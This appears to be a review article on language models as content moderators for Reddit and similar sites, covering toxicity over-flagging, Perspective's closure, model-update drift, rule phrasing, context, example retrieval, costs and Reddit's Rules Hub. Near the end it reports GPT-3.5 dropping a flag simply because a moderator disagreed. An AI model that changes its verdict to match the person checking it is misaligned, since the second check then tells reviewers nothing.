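The most recent evidence suggests that the models have a fault that noisy labels can't explain. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with crowd raters on news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled all 1.25 million comments and flagged 22% as toxic, while the raters flagged 7.6%. Much of the difference came from the word "you". Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" but not the same sentence with "they". Among comments that the raters considered harmless, it flagged 12% of those without "you" or a similar word and 51% of those with four or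 more. A single human rater, judged against the others, flagged 6% and 10%. If random disagreement among raters were the cause, that rater's errors should have risen just as steeply.

All seven models had this bias, including the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) also reports over-flagging by an automatic detector, which flagged 3.1% of posts in general AI communities, while human labellers flagged 1.8%. So the close scores in 2023 don't show that models had reached the limit of the task. The labels probably hid some differences between the models, and current models still make systematic mistakes that people don't.

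### The end of Perspective

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw explains in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and there is less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another system.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 to evaluate language models and 29 to filter models' training text. After Perspective's closure, nobody will be able to check those scores by running the classifier again. Researchers also won't be able to find out why it overrated the toxicity of some groups' speech, such as African-American English, because Jigsaw never published full details of its training labels.

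Hartmann's team released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets to preserve part of the record. They recommend that researchers replace Perspective with models that have public weights and fixed version numbers, rather than with a closed commercial model, which its owner could also change or withdraw. Until the end of the year, anyone who still has access to Perspective can score the study's 10,000 comments again and try the thresholds below 0.5, although the classifier may have changed since 2023.

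## What did the authors advise, and how has the advice fared?

Kumar and colleagues advised moderators to expect a model's decisions to change when its maker updates it, to consider phrasing rules as prohibitions, and to keep having people review the model's decisions. They thought more context and examples of past decisions would help. Later work supports the advice about updates and human review. Examples of past decisions, which they did not test, have since produced larger gains than context has. The evidence for phrasing rules as prohibitions was weak from the start.

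### Watch for model updates

The authors ran the balanced rule test on two releases of GPT-3.5, using the same prompts and comments. These are the medians across subreddits:

| | March 2023 release | June 2023 release |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68% | 63% |
| Precision | 75% | 83% |
| Recall | 63% | 40% |
| F1 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

The model's June release caught over a third fewer of the comments that moderators remove than the March release did, but it also raised fewer false alarms. Out of 100 removed and 100 kept comments, the March release caught 63 of the removed ones and, at 75% precision, wrongly flagged about 21 of the kept ones. The June release caught 40 and wrongly flagged 8.

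The newer release was clearly more cautious and agreed with moderators less often, but it may have been no worse at telling removed comments from kept ones. If the model's underlying scores follow bell curves of equal width, both pairs of rates imply the same separation between the two groups, and a stricter threshold explains the whole loss of accuracy. Yes-or-no answers aren't enough to tell whether this is what happened. The distinction matters in practice because a moderator may be able to offset caution by changing the prompt. The model's severity ratings could also have served as an adjustable threshold, but the paper reports no results for them.

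A later OpenAI model changed in the same direction. *SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared the May and August 2024 releases of GPT-4o on comments from 15 subreddits. Recall fell from 55.7% to 44.7%, while precision rose from 73.6% to 76.3%. The August release missed 2,166 comments that the May release had correctly flagged.

Zhan's team suggests using open models, which moderators can decline to update. The model then stays the same, but moderators still need to check it because their community's norms keep changing. Kumar and his co-authors called for benchmarks that monitor models continuously. A subreddit could run a small benchmark of its own by saving some comments its moderators have already ruled on and testing every new release on them. A hundred removed comments would be enough to detect a fall in recall from 63% to 40%.

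Changing the prompt can also change the results. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) tried eleven prompt templates on four open models. Scores varied less between templates for the larger models, with a standard deviation of about 0.03 for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.07 for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

### Phrase rules as prohibitions

GPT-3.5 had to name the rules broken by each comment it flagged. Kumar and colleagues used simple classifiers to label each rule as restrictive (it forbids something), prescriptive (it tells people what to do) or about formatting. They then counted how many rules of each type the model cited at least once. The last column below gives the share of flags under each type that contradicted moderators' decisions.

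| Type of rule | Number of rules | Cited at least once | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 460 | 87% | 18.5% |
| Prescriptive | 319 | 77% | 15.9% |
| Formatting | 46 | 71% | 16.9% |

The authors concluded from the third column that moderators might do better to frame rules as restrictions, but they never tested this by rewording a rule. A ban on insults will come up often however a moderator phrases it, because people often insult each other. A rule also counted if it was cited just once among about 1,000 comments, which is a poor measure of enforcement. The types overlap too. There were only 562 rules, so at least 217 must have been both restrictive and prescriptive.

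The false flags don't support the advice either, since restrictive rules had slightly more of them. Nobody can tell which type of rule the model missed most often, because the removal log doesn't record which rule a comment broke. A proper test would word the same rule in two ways, such as "No insults" and "Be civil", and run both on the same comments. At the study's prices, that would have cost about $4 for one subreddit.

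Later results suggest that how well a model enforces a rule depends a good deal on the rule's subject. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities. A model has to pick which of the community's rules a comment breaks, if any. Each violation comes with a comment from the same discussion that counts as compliant, so always answering "no rules broken" scores 50%.

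*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) lists the published scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by the subject of the rule. With full context, the model scored 69% on civility and 63% on self-promotion, but 46% on flair (the tags attached to posts and users), 44% on reposts and 42% on rules that apply only on certain days. For the last three kinds of rule, much of the evidence lies outside the comment. Identifying a repost, for example, requires knowing what else is on the subreddit.

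Mahi Kolla and three colleagues had found a related divide in *LLM-Mod* (2024), which tested GPT-3.5 on 744 posts from nine subreddits. The model recognised banned hypothetical questions about history when they contained the words "what if", but it did badly when a rule depended on the writer's stance, as on r/changemyview, where people must hold the view they post.

Overall, GPT-3.5 passed 554 of the 600 acceptable posts and caught 62 of the 144 that broke a rule. Its recall of 43% was close to the 40% in the larger study, but the two figures aren't really comparable because only 36 of the rule-breaking posts were real ones found on Reddit. The researchers wrote 47 themselves and had ChatGPT draft the other 61, aiming for violations that a keyword filter would miss.

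### Supply more context

Kumar and colleagues reran GPT-3.5 on 4,131 replies it had misclassified in the live test, this time adding to the prompt the comment each one answered. The model corrected 35% of these errors. It corrected 40% of its false flags but only 6% of the cases where it had missed a removed comment.

The paper calls this a significant improvement in performance, but the authors reran only the wrong decisions. A wrong yes-or-no answer can only change to a right one, so the test couldn't show whether the longer prompt would also turn correct decisions into errors. The uneven result is also what one would expect if the longer prompt simply made GPT-3.5 more reluctant to flag anything.

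If the parent comment also made the model withdraw 40% of its correct flags, recall in the live test would fall from 29% to about 22%, even counting the newly caught comments. If no correct decision changed, recall would rise to 33% and precision would rise from 6% to about 11%. Both calculations assume that the effect on replies holds for all comments. In either case, most flags would still not match the moderators' decisions.

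The PluRule results give a fairer picture, because they include correct decisions as well as errors. Context improved GPT-5.2's score by less than three points, from 55.0% with only the comment to a best of 57.7% with the wider discussion, the original post, information about the user and any images.

A model also has to use the context it receives. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) tested models on 2,166 combinations of image and text under large platforms' public policies. The models' weakest skills included updating a decision after the missing context arrived, working out how rules interact, and judging whether there was enough evidence to decide.

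### Show the model past decisions

The authors noted that GPT-3.5 applied rules to comments, while the older moderation tool Crossmod had learned from actual removals. They proposed combining the two approaches by adding past decisions to the prompt.

*Decoding the Rule Book* gave good reason to try this. It used the same Reddit removals and found that ChatGPT had an average F1 of 0.70 when the prompt included only the subreddit's name, and 0.68 when it included the official rules. BERT, a much smaller and older language model, reached 0.81 after training on each subreddit's past removals. But ChatGPT had to judge whether moderators would delete the comment in the first case, and whether the rules prohibited it in the second. The first question is closer to what the test measured, so the comparison doesn't show that rules are useless. On r/fantasyfootball, ChatGPT did better with the rules,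 with an F1 of 0.48 against 0.32, but BERT reached 0.82.

In the first attempt at adding examples, Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-4o two or four randomly chosen decisions from the subreddit. Its accuracy either fell or rose by less than four points.

Mazzoni and Failla instead retrieved the five past comments most similar to the one under review. They tested Jev and Laya, two models that read instructions as a language model does but return a choice and a probability rather than text. They counted an answer as correct only if the model picked the right rule or correctly found no violation.

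| | Written rules only | Rules and five similar decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, six largest PluRule communities | 52.7% | 65.1% |
| Jev, full PluRule test set | 48.4% | 53.6% |
| Jev, Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| Laya, six largest PluRule communities | 38.1% | 36.7% |
| Laya, full PluRule test set | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| Laya, Facebook's hate-speech policy | 6.2% | 15.5% |

In the six large communities, the share of violations for which Jev picked the right rule rose from 37% to 62%. It passed about 68% of compliant comments either way, so the gain didn't come from flagging more of everything. The gain was similar when all the examples came from a separate training set.

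The written rules added little once Jev had the examples. In one comparison, where it could choose only among rules that appeared in the retrieved decisions, it scored 72.5% with the examples alone and 71.1% with the text of the rules as well.

The gain on the full test set is probably smaller because many communities have few past decisions. The five examples included the rule in question about half the time for violations of civility rules, but only 12% of the time for reposts. Laya's results also show that a model may not use examples well even when they are relevant.

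Communities with thousands of past moderation decisions can train their own model. Zhan and colleagues trained small open models on 8,000 comments from each subreddit, half of them removed. The best small model averaged 78% accuracy, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, which was given the rules and the preceding comment. The small model caught 78% of removed comments and GPT-4o caught 45%, although the large models were more often right when they flagged a comment.

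A new subreddit might use a model trained on other subreddits. Models trained on r/science and r/history reached 65% on r/askscience, where the large models averaged 53%. But the researchers chose these as the best of many after seeing the test results, and a new community would have to guess which model to use. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained lightweight models on data from Reddit and the similar site Lemmy to choose the broken rule from a community's full list. They report that the models also worked on communities and rules absent from the training data.

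A model that learns from past decisions also learns moderators' bad habits. *Decoding the Rule Book* tested 60 classifiers, each trained on one subreddit's past removals. The test used 50 comments that chatbots had written to mention moderators without criticising them, and 16 of the classifiers flagged every one. The researchers then found a similar pattern in the real removals. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments containing the word "mod".

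### Keep people involved

Kumar and colleagues wanted human review to continue, but thought a model could serve as a second check on moderators, since about half of its false positives on r/worldnews looked like real violations. They also recommended testing models alongside working moderators, which their study had not done.

Moderators often disagree with each other, which makes review harder to organise. Alipour and colleagues studied 4.3 million entries in the public moderation logs of 24 subreddits, many of them political. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators took opposite actions on the same comment or post. When one human moderator reversed another, the second moderator had on average 51 days' more experience.

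The team then asked six language models to predict the final decision from the comment, the subreddit's description and its rules. Each score below is the mean of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals, and random guessing would give about 0.5.

| | Undisputed human decisions | Decisions that human moderators disputed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 |
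| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 |

Even the undisputed decisions were hard, probably because the acceptable comments here were ones that moderators had reviewed and approved, and such comments tend to resemble removed ones. The paper cites *Watch Your Language* as evidence that models given a subreddit's rules can detect violations "with high accuracy", but the median accuracy of 64% in that study hardly supports the claim.

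A model could pass uncertain cases to people, but its confidence is only a rough guide to which cases those are. Given rules and examples, Jev was at least 80% confident in 41% of its decisions on the full PluRule test set. Those decisions were right 68% of the time, compared with 54% of all its decisions.

A second check is also of little use if the model too readily changes its answer to match the moderator's. In *LLM-Mod*, GPT-3.5 flagged a pun about working "8 hours gay" as discriminatory, then withdrew the flag when a researcher acting as a moderator told it that the joke didn't discriminate. This is a single example from an old model, but it suggests recording the model's verdict before showing it the moderator's.

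### What the checks cost

Kumar and colleagues considered the models too expensive for most moderation. Their rule test cost $175 for about 95,000 comments, or just under a fifth of a cent each. At that rate, a subreddit with 10,000 comments a day would need about $6,700 a year, a lot for volunteers to pay.

The moderators' time could easily cost more than the model. At the live test's error rates, GPT-3.5 would flag about 920 comments a day, and reading them at ten seconds each would take about two and a half hours. A cheaper model with the same error rates would not reduce that work.

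The 2023 bill is a poor guide to current prices because newer models have replaced GPT-3.5. Running a small model can also avoid per-query charges. The BERT-sized classifiers in *Decoding the Rule Book* each took less than two hours to train on one graphics card. Cost was still a concern with paid models in 2026, when Alipour and colleagues used a single prompt template for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash partly to limit spending.

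### Reddit's Rules Hub

Reddit now has its own tool for this kind of moderation, called Rules Hub. It uses AI to judge whether a post or comment violates the "intent" of a subreddit's rules, according to Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (5 August 2026). Moderators can choose whether to use it, and whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. When the article appeared, Reddit had tested the tool in more than 700 communities and planned a wider release later that year.

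To judge the tool's accuracy, outsiders would need to know how often moderators uphold its flags and how many violations it misses, which the number of communities doesn't show. Until then, it matters a great deal whether the tool flags content or removes it. In the logs that Alipour and colleagues studied, 93% of the disputes that a bot began and a person ended were removals by the bot that a person reversed. Those bots mostly matched keywords, so an AI tool might do better, but if it removed content automatically, its mistakes would remain until somebody noticed them.

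Some moderators doubt that Rules Hub can replace AutoModerator. ZURB quotes one who said it could enforce only two of their subreddit's eight rules. In the 2023 test, GPT-3.5 cited 83% of the rules at least once, but citing a rule is much easier than enforcing it reliably. Conventional filters are still better for some rules, such as a minimum comment length, which a program can check exactly. Reddit's vice president of community conceded that Rules Hub was "not even close" to replacing AutoModerator, though the company still intends to move moderators to it.
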